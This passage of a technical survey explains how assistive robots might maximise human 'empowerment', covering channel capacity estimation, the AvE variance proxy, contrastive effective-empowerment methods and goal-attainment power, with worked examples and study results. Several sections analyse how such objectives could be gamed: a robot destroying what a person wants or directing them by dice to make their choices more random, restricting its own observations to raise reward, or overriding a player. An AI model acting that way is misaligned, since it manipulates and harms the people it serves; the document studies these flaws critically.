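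Heitzig and Potham also require every state to belong to at least one possible goal, so that no state is left out entirely. This is a weak safeguard, because the goals "be in the left-hand room" and "be in the right-hand room" together cover all six cells of the two-room example but still treat every cell within a room as the same. Heitzig and Potham warn that the choice of goals and of the model's level of detail could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models and wishful thinking. The danger is greatest if the robot learns the abstraction while being scored by it, because it could then raise its score by counting whatever differences are easiest to provide.

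Counting too few differences causes different problems from counting too many. If only the room a person is in counts and the door is shut, their empowerment is 0 bits whether they can walk around or the robot has strapped them to a chair, so the robot has no reason not to strap them in. An irrelevant feature does serious damage only when it competes with something the person cares about. This favours keeping a feature when in doubt, but only up to a point, because each extra switch on the board makes it harder for the choice of rooms to outweigh the choice of switch settings.

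## Computing channel capacity, and the spread of outcomes as a substitute

Once a designer has chosen the horizon and the outcomes that count, the robot has to compute the person's empowerment. In a deterministic world, it can count the states the person can reach. In a noisy one, it has to find the best distribution over the person's action sequences, and repeat the search for every state its own next action might lead to. Exact methods soon become too slow, so most systems use approximations, which can change which state the robot prefers.

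### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm

The standard method for a finite channel is the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut proposed independently in 1972. It usually starts by giving every action sequence the same probability. Other starting points also work, but a sequence that starts at zero stays there. Each round then has three steps:

1. Work out how likely each outcome is overall, q(s′), under the current probabilities p(a).
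2. Score each sequence by how much its outcomes differ from that overall pattern:

$$d(a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{P(s' \mid a)}{q(s')}.$$

3. Multiply each probability by 2 to the power of its score, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The average score, weighted by p(a), is the mutual information for the current probabilities. The program stops when this average hardly changes between rounds.

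The random door is a good test because its capacity is known to be exactly log₂ 2.25, or 1.170 bits. The person is in cell 3 and moves left, stays or moves right, and moving right works half the time. If the three actions are equally likely, the person ends in cell 2 a third of the time, in cell 3 half the time and in cell 4 a sixth of the time. Moving left scores log₂ 3 = 1.58, because it leads to a cell that no other action reaches. Staying scores log₂ 2 = 1. Moving right scores 0.79, the average of 0 for landing in cell 3 and 1.58 for landing in cell 4. The mean of the three scores is 1.126 bits. The update multiplies the actions' probabilities by 3, 2 and √3, then rescales them to about 0.45, 0.30 and 0.26.

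| Updates | Left | Stay | Right | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.126 bits |
| 1 | 0.446 | 0.297 | 0.257 | 1.167 bits |
| 2 | 0.445 | 0.310 | 0.245 | 1.169 bits |
| 3 | 0.445 | 0.319 | 0.236 | 1.170 bits |
| Limit | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 1.170 bits |

The value settles well before the probabilities do, which suits a robot that needs only the value. Stopping early can only underestimate the capacity, because no distribution does better than the best one. The highest score of any single action is never below the capacity, so it limits the error. After three updates, the figure is 1.170 and the highest score is 1.194, so the capacity must lie between them. At the limit, every action the distribution uses has a score equal to the capacity.

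One round of the Arimoto-Blahut algorithm takes time proportional to the number of inputs times the number of outcomes. Fasoulakis, Varsos and Traganitis explain in *Revisit the Arimoto-Blahut Algorithm* (2024) that Arimoto's analysis implies the algorithm takes at most on the order of log(m)/ε rounds to get within ε of the capacity for m inputs. They argue that for a fixed tolerance, on the order of log(log(m)/ε) rounds is enough.

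The main problem, though, is the number of action sequences rather than the number of rounds. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the horizon, while its logarithm grows only linearly. A person with three actions has 9 sequences over two steps, 59,049 over ten and about 3.5 billion over twenty, even though every sequence ends in one of the same six cells.

*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* tries a sample of action sequences, rather than all of them, and counts the different states they end in. This method is for deterministic worlds, where the sample may miss some reachable states but every state counted is reachable, so the result is never too high. In a noisy world, the count would also include states that the person reached by chance.

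### Estimates for continuous worlds

Positions and speeds are continuous, so there is no finite list of outcomes to sum over. The simplest solution is to divide them into bins, but this can make equivalent positions look different. Salge and colleagues give the example of an agent that moves along a line in steps of 0.2, with positions rounded to the nearest whole number. At 1.5 a single step can take it to either of two bins, while at 1.0 it stays in the same one, so it appears to have more control at 1.5 even though the line is the same everywhere. If the bins are very fine and there are few samples, each action seems to have its own outcome, and the estimate is too high.

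#### Monte Carlo estimates

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, by Jung, Polani and Stone, describes a method that doesn't use bins. The method keeps the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm but scores each sequence by drawing random samples of where that sequence might end and averaging the logarithm over those samples. It assumes Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to calculate how likely each sample is under every sequence.

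The program compares every sample with every sequence, so the work grows with the square of the number of sequences. For the single pendulum, five possible forces over three steps give 125 sequences. With 200 samples each, the program makes about three million comparisons for every state it scores. According to Salge and colleagues, all the applications in the paper had to run offline, which rules the method out for a robot that must react in real time.

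Random sampling can make the estimate too high or too low. In one bicycle test, the program kept an upright bicycle from falling when it began to tip one way at 20 degrees per second, but not when it began to tip the other way at the same speed. With more samples, the program could prevent the fall in both cases.

The program introduces another error when it has to learn how the pendulum moves. It predicts several steps ahead by feeding its average prediction for one step into the next, which tends to understate the accumulated uncertainty. Outcomes are easier to distinguish when they appear less noisy, so this should raise the empowerment estimate. The researchers consider the error negligible over the three to five steps they used.

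#### The linear-Gaussian approximation

A much faster route assumes that small changes in the actions have proportional effects on the outcome:

$$S = TA + Z,$$

where A lists the person's actions over the horizon, T is a matrix and Z is Gaussian noise. The average squared size of the actions, called their power, must not exceed a limit P. Without a limit, the person could make their actions large enough to overcome any noise, and the capacity would be infinite.

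A standard technique, singular value decomposition, splits this channel into separate ones that do not interfere with each other. If channel i has a gain gᵢ (its squared strength divided by the variance of the noise) and receives power Pᵢ, the capacity is

$$C = \max_{\sum_i P_i \le P}\; \sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + g_i P_i).$$

The water-filling algorithm finds the division of power that gives the highest capacity. Suppose a joystick drives a wheelchair forwards with a gain of 4 and sideways with a gain of 1. The first 0.75 units of power all go to forward movement, where they add the most capacity. After that, extra power adds the same capacity in either direction, so the algorithm divides the rest equally. With 2 units in total, forward movement gets 1.375 and sideways movement 0.625, for a capacity of 1.70 bits, compared with 1.66 for an even split.

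This approximation is exact if the world is linear with Gaussian noise. Otherwise it can err in either direction, and Salge and colleagues derive no bounds on the error. Suppose there is a wall half a metre in front of the person. Small movements don't reach it, so the approximation extends their effect straight through the wall and gives too high a value. If a door opens only when someone presses a button firmly, the value is too low, because small presses do nothing and the approximation misses the person's ability to open the door. This is a serious weakness for an assistant, whose most useful actions often create new options.

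*Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) uses neural networks to learn the matrix from samples, so the method also works from camera images and for systems whose equations are unknown. It does not need a lower bound, but it still assumes a linear channel with Gaussian noise.

Shah and colleagues use the approximation for several agents at once. They calculate how the group would move if no agent acted, then how each agent's small actions would change that motion. The computation needed to combine these effects grows with the square of the number of agents. In the flock, however, distant agents had almost no effect on each other, so a program could skip most pairs.

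In their pendulum experiment, the approximation also guides one agent to help another. An elastic tendon joins two motor-driven pendulums, and the agent on the right maximises the empowerment of the agent on the left. The left pendulum then reaches the upright position in many cases where its motor is too weak to do so if each agent acts for itself. Both agents were simulated, so the experiment does not test whether the approximation suits a person.

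#### Variational bounds

Mutual information can also be written the other way round, as the uncertainty about the actions before seeing the outcome minus the uncertainty afterwards. Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, train a neural network, the decoder, to guess from the first and last states which actions came between them. If q is the probability that the decoder gives to the actions that really occurred, then

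$$I(A;S' \mid s) \;\ge\; H(A \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\!\left[\log_2 q(A \mid s, S')\right].$$

The right-hand side never exceeds the true value, and equals it only when the decoder's probabilities are correct. With the random door and equal probabilities for the three actions, a person who ends in cell 3 stayed with probability 2/3 and tried to move right with probability 1/3. A decoder that assigns these probabilities gives the correct 1.126 bits. One that assigns 1/2 to each action gives 1.085 bits, and one that assigns probability 1 to staying gives minus infinity, because it assigns probability 0 to an action that the person sometimes takes.

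The method needs only examples of actions and their results, not an explicit model of the world. Mohamed and Rezende alternate between improving the decoder and shifting probability towards action sequences that the decoder can identify. They also train a network to estimate a state's empowerment in a single pass. Its estimate can exceed the true value because the network only approximates the lower bound. They report that the resulting behaviour matches that of agents using exact values, where these are available.

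A decoder is usually worst in situations that were rare in its training data, so the bound is further below the true value there. The robot would therefore undervalue those situations, just as it does when its model of the world has gaps. If the bound were too low by the same amount everywhere, the robot's ranking of states would not change.

### Assistance via Empowerment

Du and colleagues wanted a robot that could learn while a person was using it, and considered all these estimates too slow. Their system, AvE, was the first learned assistant to maximise human empowerment, or at least a stand-in for it. They believe it was also the first to use the idea successfully with real users. The robot learns by trial and error to maximise a discounted sum of the reward

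$$R(s_r, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_r, s_h) + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h),$$

where s_r and s_h are the states of the robot and the person. The original reward covers anything the robot should do regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions, and c sets the weight of human empowerment. The person's own behaviour enters only through the way the world changes.

For the user study, Du and colleagues replaced the empowerment term with a proxy. The program simulates random action sequences from the current state and returns the variance of the final states. It does not search for the best distribution over actions.

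They present the proxy as an analogy to the method of sampling sequences and counting final states, and do not derive it from the definition of capacity. They use variance instead of a count because almost every final state is different in a continuous world. As supporting evidence, they plot the proxy for a pendulum. Like empowerment, it is highest when the pendulum is upright and low when the pendulum has too little energy to swing all the way up.

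### When spread and capacity disagree

The proxy assumes that noise is the same everywhere and weak compared with the effect of the actions. The linear-Gaussian channel shows why this matters. With one action variable and one outcome variable, its capacity is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 \frac{V}{N},$$

where V is the variance of the outcome under the best input and N is the variance of the noise. If N is the same in every state, a larger spread always means a larger capacity. If N varies, a large spread may come entirely from noise.

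In the two-room example, the proxy correctly favours an open door. From cell 3, one random step gives the person's position a variance of 0.67 if the door is open and 0.22 if it is shut. But suppose the robot could instead put the person on one of two trolleys. The first has two buttons, one for cell 1 and one for cell 6. The second rolls to a random cell whatever the passenger does.

| Situation | Possible final cells | Variance | Capacity |
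|---|---|---|---|
| Walking from cell 3, door open | 2, 3, 4 | 0.67 | 1.58 bits |
| Trolley with two buttons | 1, 6 | 6.25 | 1 bit |
| Trolley that ignores its passenger | 1 to 6 | 2.92 | 0 bits |

The variance proxy wrongly scores both trolleys above walking. Noise explains the mistake only for the second trolley, because the one with two buttons works perfectly. The two-button trolley scores too high because variance increases with the distance between outcomes, whereas capacity depends on how many outcomes the person can choose from.

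Using random actions also undercounts options that take some skill to use. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* gives an example with two useful choices and a dead end that most random sequences eventually reach. Over five steps, random actions give the equivalent of only 1.14 distinguishable outcomes, while the best distribution of actions still gives 2. The same method would undervalue a narrow ramp for a wheelchair user, because random steering would usually go over the edge.

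The algorithm as written may have another flaw. It flattens the final states into a single list of numbers before taking the variance, which mixes the coordinates. If every simulation ended at the same point, with a horizontal position of 0 and a height of 1, the variance would be 0.25 instead of 0. If the code follows the written version, the proxy partly rewards where the person is, regardless of what they can do there.

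### The grid world with an oracle

In the grid-world comparison with goal inference, Du and colleagues estimated empowerment by sampling 1,000 sequences and taking the logarithm of the number of different final arrangements of the person and blocks. They tested both the person boxed in at the centre and one trapped in a corner by two blocks. They also included an oracle assistant that knows the goal.

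| Assistant | Corner: success, mean steps | Centre: success, mean steps |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, short and correct list | 100%, 4.35 | 100%, 2.57 |
| Empowerment | 100%, 5.24 | 100%, 4.80 |
| Spread of final states | 99%, 8.79 | 100%, 6.71 |
| Oracle | 100%, 4.10 | 100%, 1.91 |

The step counts exclude failed trials. In the corner, goal inference still succeeded in 92% of trials when its short list left out the true goal, and in 90% when it treated every cell as a possible goal. It failed much less often there than at the centre.

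The assistant using the proxy got the person to the goal nearly every time, but it took 68% longer in the corner and 40% longer at the centre than the one that counted final states. Its only failures came from pushing a block onto the goal, which was also how goal inference failed. Knowing the goal helped most at the centre, where the oracle needed fewer than half as many steps as the empowerment assistant.

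### The lunar lander

The main test was Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land between two flags. The robot was a copilot that could change the player's input. It earned a reward for landing in the right place but could not see the flags, only the player's last 20 actions. In one version it also received a bonus based on the proxy, which was calculated from ten random simulations of where the lander would end up.

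Du and colleagues first tried simulated pilots, which were flawed versions of a pilot that had learned to play while able to see the goal. The original pilot landed successfully 58.2% of the time on its own.

| Simulated pilot | Alone | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Often repeats its last action | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
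| Only steers left and right | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The bonus helped most when the pilot made random mistakes, a case in which the ordinary copilot did worse than no copilot. It made almost no difference for the pilot that repeated its actions. The researchers tried bonus weights from 0.00001 to 10 and kept the best, 0.001, which may make the results look slightly better than they should.

Twenty people aged 21 to 49 then played the game. After 25 practice rounds, each played 50 rounds with each copilot, without knowing how the two differed. The researchers varied the order of the copilots. Both copilots had trained for 500 rounds with the simulated pilot that repeats its actions, and they continued to learn from each player. Players landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the bonus and 17% without it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.0001).

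The survey is weaker evidence that players had more control. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the bonus and 3.6 without, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. The only significant difference was in agreement that the copilot made parts of the task easier (6.4 with the bonus and 5.55 without). Players commented that the copilot with the bonus steadied the lander but left them less control over the side thrusters. When the researchers set the bonus weight too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered.

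The copilot learned to steady the lander without anyone programming it to, which is a point in the method's favour. But the study didn't compare it with a copilot rewarded simply for flying steadily, so the gain might come from stability alone rather than anything specific to empowerment.

### What the reviewers objected to

The four NeurIPS 2020 reviewers of the paper by Du and colleagues supported acceptance and praised the user study, but several questioned the proxy. One thought the proxy was too different from empowerment for the work to count as an application of empowerment. Others pointed out that both test worlds were simple, with few actions, and that in both, being able to reach more states directly improved the chance of reaching the goal.

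One reviewer asked what a robotic wheelchair using the proxy would do at a road. Using the pedestrian crossing almost always ends on the other side, while crossing through traffic can end in many different ways, so the proxy might favour crossing through traffic. This is a more dangerous version of the problem in the table above, where the trolley ignores its passenger. The same reviewer suspected that the bonus discouraged landing, because random simulations end in much the same place once the lander is near its goal. They also asked whether the copilot was really ignorant of the goal, since it was rewarded for landing there and could try to infer the location from the player's actions.

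Du and colleagues responded by adding the proxy to the grid-world comparison, and the reviewer who had raised the wheelchair case found the result convincing. The result shows that the proxy can produce useful behaviour, but it provides little evidence about how the proxy handles uneven noise, because the blocks do not move unpredictably like traffic. In the published paper, Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy is sensitive to noise that varies between states and that too large a bonus can prevent landing, and they leave a rigorous study of the proxy to future work.

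Another reviewer asked whether 50 rounds with a person taught the copilots anything beyond their earlier training and wrote that the response did not address this. The decision to accept the paper by Du and colleagues still lists the simple test worlds and the assumption of weak, uniform noise as clear limitations.

Later work has moved away from the spread of outcomes. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* instead trains a model to distinguish real pairs of actions and later states from mismatched ones, and uses the resulting contrastive estimates to measure how much the person's actual actions influence later states.

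## Measuring the influence the person actually exerts

Effective empowerment leaves out the search for the best distribution over actions that channel capacity requires. It is the mutual information between actions and later states when the person follows their own policy, π_h:

$$I(A;\,S' \mid s, \pi_h, \pi_r), \qquad A \sim \pi_h(\cdot \mid s).$$

In the two-room example, with the person in cell 3 and one step to take, the score now depends on who the person is:

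| How the person moves | Door shut | Door open | Gain from opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best distribution (channel capacity) | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | 0.58 bits |
| Each move equally likely | 0.92 bits | 1.58 bits | 0.67 bits |
| Right 90%, left 5%, stay 5% | 0.29 bits | 0.57 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Always right | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

Mutual information never exceeds the entropy of the action, so a person whose next action is certain always has zero effective empowerment. For example, a robot that maximises the effective empowerment of a person who always walks right has no reason to open the door in their way, even though they can get through only if it is open.

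### What the change gains

Despite this, there are good reasons to use the person's real behaviour. One is that options the person never takes no longer count. Uncovering a shaft in the floor of cell 3 raises the person's capacity from 1.58 to 2 bits, but adds nothing to the effective empowerment of someone who never jumps. Effective empowerment also includes people's mistakes rather than assuming that they react perfectly. This partly answers *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which criticises the empowerment literature for ignoring bounded rationality, the limits on how well people choose.

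Measuring actual influence can also lead to the right choice between the seven switches and the four rooms. Capacity is higher for the switches, at 9 bits against 3.70. But Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate that if each room is equally likely to be the goal, a person who heads straight for theirs generates 2 bits of information when the rooms are open and none when they are blocked. They include the main method based on effective empowerment among those their objection applies to, but in this example it applies only if the person plays with the switches. Someone who finds the rooms blocked and starts flipping switches or waiting at random, with all eight choices equally likely, generates 3 bits per step, so the switches score higher again.

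### Influence on a discounted future

Vivek Myers and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*. They measure how much the person's current action affects a discounted future state S⁺, read off at a random later time (the closer γ is to 1, the later on average). The robot's objective is the discounted total of this influence over all the states the pair passes through:

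$$\mathcal{E}(\pi_h,\pi_r) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(A_t;\,S^+ \mid S_t)\right],$$

where the mutual information depends on both policies.

This measure takes one action at a time as its input and treats the person's later actions as part of the channel, so the person's own unpredictability can lower their measured influence. If the person in cell 3 moves at random with the door open, their first move carries 1.58 bits about their position after one step but only 0.61 bits about their position after two, because the second random move blurs the effect of the first.

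Myers and colleagues describe the mutual information geometrically, as the distance from the average distribution of future states to the furthest one that an action can produce. This is true of channel capacity, the maximum mutual information over all policies, which their method does not compute. It is not true of an arbitrary policy. For example, when the person moves at random and the door is shut, the furthest distribution (from moving left) is 1.58 bits from the average, but the mutual information is only 0.92 bits.

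### Estimating influence from real and mismatched pairs

Calculating the objective directly would require the probability of every later state after every action. Myers and colleagues instead estimate it by contrastive learning, which trains neural networks to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. A real pair is a recorded moment and a state that followed it some steps later. One network, φ, converts the present state and both agents' actions into a list of numbers, and another, ψ, converts the later state into a second list. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives the pair's score. Training raises the score for real pairs and lowers it for mismatched pairs, in which the later state followed a different moment.

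A third network, φ′, does the same job as φ without seeing the person's action. After ideal training, the first score gives the logarithm of how much likelier the later state is, given the present state and both actions, than it is in the recordings as a whole. The score from φ′ gives the same comparison without the person's action. Subtracting one from the other leaves what the person's action contributed, and this is the robot's reward:

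$$r = \bigl(\varphi(s,a_r,a_h) - \varphi'(s,a_r)\bigr)^{\top}\psi(s^+) \;\approx\; \log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s,a_r,a_h)}{P(s^+ \mid s,a_r)} + \text{constant}.$$

When the person who moves at random behind the shut door steps left, for example, their action makes the outcome three times as likely as it was before they chose, which is worth log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. When they stay or push against the door, the outcome becomes only 1.5 times as likely, which is worth 0.58 bits. The average over the three moves is the 0.92 bits in the table.

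The unknown constant does not affect which policy is best if every run lasts the same time. It could matter if a run ends when the person reaches their goal, because a positive constant would then reward the robot for delaying them.

Training repeats three steps:

1. The person and the robot act together, and the program stores what happens.
2. The program updates the three networks on the stored experience.
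3. It updates the robot's policy by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), using the reward above.

The robot therefore needs no model of the world or list of goals, but it must observe the person's actions. Myers and colleagues call the method ESR, for "Empowerment via Successor Representations". In their tests, a robot that considered only the influence of the present step did much worse than one that looked ahead with γ = 0.9. Hiding the robot's own action from the networks also hurt performance, mostly in the harder tasks, probably because the estimates became noisier.

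### Blocks and kitchens

The first test used harder versions of the movable-block grid world where Du and colleagues had compared empowerment with goal inference. With two blocks, ESR reached about the same reward as AvE, the method based on the spread of outcomes, but learned more slowly. With five, seven and ten blocks, ESR did clearly better than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random. Goal inference and a method that inferred the person's reward also failed on all but the easiest version.

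The second test was Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The simulated person was a network trained to imitate recorded play, and the assistant could carry ingredients and dishes around the kitchen. The average rewards were:

| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.00 | 60.33 | 36.71 | 59.36 |
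| Coordination Ring | 8.40 | 5.96 | 5.69 | 6.02 |
| Cramped Room | 91.33 | 39.24 | 5.13 | 69.26 |

ESR scored 21% to 40% more than the random assistant, while neither of the other methods clearly beat the random assistant in any kitchen. These gains are substantial for a robot that never saw the game's score. However, the comparison included no assistant trained on the score, so we can't tell how much of the possible help ESR provided.

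In the ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another, although a second pot was nearly full. Myers and colleagues explain that it was following the person's lead to give their actions more effect. A robot whose only objective was to serve soup quickly might have finished the other pot.

None of the experiments involved real people or varied how predictable the simulated person was. The researchers also warn that a robot able to restrict what it observes might do so to raise its reward instead of helping.

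### From influence to reward

Myers and colleagues also tried to prove that effective empowerment helps people get what they want, which they believe was the first formal link between maximising empowerment and maximising reward. Their theorem considers a person whose reward function, R, says how much they value each state. The robot does not know R, and the result concerns the average over many possible reward functions:

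$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}_\gamma(\pi_h,\pi_r)} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, J_\gamma.$$

Here J is the person's average discounted reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and e is about 2.718. Information is measured in nats (natural-logarithm units), each equal to about 1.44 bits. The person is "Boltzmann-rational", meaning they take each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the expected reward after that action. β describes how reliably they choose well. At β = 0 they act at random, and when β is large they nearly always take the best action.

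Besides this model of the person, the theorem requires:

- Skill coverage. Every way of distributing a fixed amount of reward over the states is equally likely.
- Ergodicity. Under some pair of policies, every state has a positive probability of occurring later.
- A long horizon, with γ close enough to 1.

The version of effective empowerment in the proof also takes the person's whole history into account, including their past actions. This makes no difference if the state already records the history.

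The proof uses the fact that the direct effect of any single action eventually disappears, so an action is informative about the distant future only because it reveals the person's goal, R. Influence is therefore at most the information that actions carry about R. Actions can carry much of this information only if they differ in how much reward they bring and the person favours the better ones. The final steps use this to derive a bound on the person's reward.

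Skill coverage assumes away the problem of irrelevant freedom. In the world of switches and rooms, it treats people as equally likely to value a particular setting of the board and a particular room. Myers and colleagues note that the argument can work for other distributions, but that the objective then generally needs a correction in favour of the states people are more likely to want. To make that correction, a designer has to know something about people's goals, which the method was meant to make unnecessary.

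The ergodicity assumption is also too weak for the proof, because it requires only that every state can occur, while the proof requires the distant future to be independent of what the person does now. A person who must choose between two rooms, each of which locks permanently behind them, is a counterexample to the inequality. Every state can occur, so the assumption holds. Averaged over reward functions, the person chooses each room equally often, so for γ near 1 their influence approaches ln 2, or 0.69, and its square root is 0.83. If β = 1, the right-hand side of the inequality cannot exceed 1/e, or 0.37, so the inequality fails. Irreversible choices like this one are also where a robot's help or interference matters most.

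Even where distant effects do wear off, the inequality gives the weakest guarantee for the people who choose best. Rearranging it gives a minimum reward of (e/β)√ℰ. If ℰ is 0.25, the minimum is 0.14 for β = 10 and 0.014 for β = 100. A capable person may do far better than the minimum, but we can't tell from low influence whether they do.

### A person who has made up their mind

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the reason in general form. They use directed information, which counts only the effect of actions on later states, and let G be the person's goal and ξ the path of states. The influence that the person's real behaviour generates then splits into two parts:

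$$I(A \to \xi \mid s) = I(G;\,\xi \mid s) + I(A \to \xi \mid G, s).$$

The first part, called goal revelation, is how much an observer of the path would learn about which goal the person was pursuing. The second is the effect of variation in the person's actions that the goal does not explain, such as hesitation, exploration and mistakes.

If the person always acts the same way for a given goal in a given situation, the second part is zero, and all the information they generate is about which goal they had. If the goal was also never in doubt, the first part is zero, and so is the total. This applies to the person who always walks right, but also to someone who reacts skilfully to everything around them on the way to a known destination. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that generating as much information as possible is the opposite of pursuing a goal, because it requires randomness, which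 pursuing a goal tends to eliminate.

A person who has already decided what to do can still have influence in the relevant sense, because their actions could have been different. The person behind the door could have turned left, and would have if their goal had been in cell 1. A score of zero means only that their actual choices did not vary.

### Averaging over many goals

A robot that does not know the person's goal can treat it as random. Suppose the person in cell 3 is equally likely to want cell 2, cell 3 or cell 4, and always takes the right action for their goal. To the robot, the three moves are equally likely, so the score is 0.92 bits with the door shut and 1.58 with it open. The robot now has a reason to open the door, even though the person does not act erratically, whichever goal they have.

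ESR can do this averaging without a list of goals. If people with different goals pass through the same states during training, and the states do not reveal each person's goal, the networks learn the pooled behaviour. A robot that learns from one person with one routine has no such variety to average over.

The average also fails as the robot learns more about the person. Suppose the person in cell 3 pushes against the shut door and the state records this. The only remaining goal is then cell 4, so their next move and all later moves are certain, and opening the door no longer adds anything to the average. The robot therefore has the least reason to help when the person has shown most clearly what they want. The theorem's version of effective empowerment has this problem because it conditions on the whole history.

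Pooling over goals also counts distinct behaviours rather than goals. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, the path reveals at most 1 bit, however well people achieve their goals.

In randomly generated worlds, the pooled score stays fairly close to capacity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 worlds of 50 states each, in which a person had eight actions and five possible outcomes and always chose the action most likely to achieve their goal. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits, of which the person's actual choices generated 0.497, but the two measures agreed on the best state in only 57.8% of the worlds. The researchers point out that the setup favours agreement, because every outcome was a goal the person might have.

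The remaining difficulty is that a path can identify a goal without fulfilling it. Suppose the person in cell 3 uses a wheelchair, and the robot swaps the chair's left and right controls. If the person steers as before, each choice still leads to a different outcome, so the score with the door open remains 1.58 bits. But a person who wants cell 2 now ends up in cell 4, and vice versa. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove in general that changing which goal leads to which path has no effect on goal revelation, even if nobody reaches their goal any more. In one of their examples, the interaction reveals 0.9 bits about the goal whether people reach it 90% of the time or never.

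A person who notices the swap can adjust. A 2022 method for adaptive interfaces by Reddy, Levine and Dragan relies on something similar. It assumes that people give noisier commands through a confusing interface, so it adds a reward for commands that depend closely on the situation. This may work while people are still learning, but the robot would have to tell confusion from ordinary variety in what people want.

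### What the robot gains from an erratic person

With the door open, effective empowerment over a single step is the entropy of the person's next move. It is zero for someone who knows where they are going and 1.58 bits for someone wandering at random. A robot that maximises it therefore gains by making a purposeful person wander at random, while one that maximises channel capacity gains nothing, because channel capacity is the same for both people.

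The Boltzmann model used in the theorem makes the incentive easy to calculate. Suppose the person wants a book in cell 4, worth 1 to them, and the other cells are worth nothing. With β = 3 and the door open, they walk right 91% of the time, and their effective empowerment for that step, which is the robot's reward, is 0.53 bits. If the robot destroys the book, the person has no reason to prefer any cell, so their moves become equally likely and the robot's reward for that step about triples, to 1.58 bits.

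If the robot rolls a die to tell the person where to go, and the person obeys, the person's moves still vary and determine where they end up. They therefore score 1.58 bits without deciding anything, as long as the state does not record the instruction.

None of this happened in the published experiments, where the assistant could only move blocks or kitchen items. A robot that talks to people or chooses what they see would have more ways to unsettle them. Myers and colleagues raise a related concern about commitments in general. They do not want an assistant to discourage people from having children just because families with children can go on fewer kinds of holiday.

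### When the state is a document

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adapts effective empowerment to an assistant that suggests code. The state is the text so far, the person's action is the next token (a word or part of a word) they type, and with γ = 0 only the immediate effect counts. A token's influence cannot exceed its entropy, which the paper estimates from the probability a language model assigns to the token the person typed. The assistant is then trained to supply the longest stretch of a recorded program that is sufficiently predictable under the model, and to stop there so that the person makes the next uncertain choice. With a simulated programmer, one assistant trained this way led to correct solutions for 17.6% of problems, against at most 7.0% for the alternatives. In a study with 18 people, 14 preferred the trained assistant to an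 untrained one limited to 20 tokens, and participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions against 6.2% for the untrained one. The trained assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, which could explain much of the preference. The method still leaves decisions to the person but keeps little of the original measure. Because a document records every token, a token's influence on the next version of the text is just its unpredictability, so an arbitrary variable name counts as much as the choice of algorithm if both are equally hard to guess.

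## Counting attainable goals instead of distinguishable states

Individual power depends on whether a person can get what they want. To calculate it, the robot estimates how likely the person would be to reach each of their possible goals if they tried, and adds up the results. Channel capacity and effective empowerment don't depend on whether the person gets what they want, because they measure how much the person's actions reveal about what follows.

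Heitzig and Potham (2025) introduced the measure as "ICCEA power" in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* simplifies the definition and derives more of it from explicit requirements. Both papers are preprints.

### From one goal to a score in bits

A goal here is a set of states that would satisfy the person, such as "be in cell 4". The robot needs a list of possible goals, 𝒢, and a model of the person's behaviour, π_h(· | s, g), which gives the probability of each action in state s if the person were pursuing goal g. Goal-attainment capability is then

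$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ satisfies } g,\\ 0 & \text{if the interaction has ended without } g,\\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[C_g(S') \mid s, \pi_h(\cdot \mid s,g), \pi_r\right] & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where S′ is the next state and γ is a discount below 1. This is the probability that the person reaches the goal, with a deduction for every step it takes.

Suppose that γ is 0.9, the person in cell 3 wants to be in cell 4, and the robot tosses a coin at each step to open or shut the door. The person tries the door at every step, getting through half the time and otherwise staying in cell 3. Their capability C therefore satisfies C = 0.9 × (½ + ½C), which gives about 0.82. It would be 0.9 if the door were always open and 0 if it were always shut.

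Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} C_g(s)^{\zeta}, \qquad \zeta > 1.$$

(Despite the letter I, this is not a mutual information.) Someone who can immediately have any one of k goals for certain scores log₂ k bits. In the two-room example, let the goals be the six cells, let ζ (zeta) be 2, and let the person always make the best move and have plenty of time:

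| Door | Capability for cell 4 | Individual power in cell 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Always shut | 0 | 1.30 bits |
| Random at each step | 0.82 | 2.04 bits |
| Always open | 0.90 | 2.16 bits |

The measure has no fixed horizon. It discounts distant goals but still counts them, so a person in cell 1, at the far end of the room, gains 0.61 bits from an open door.

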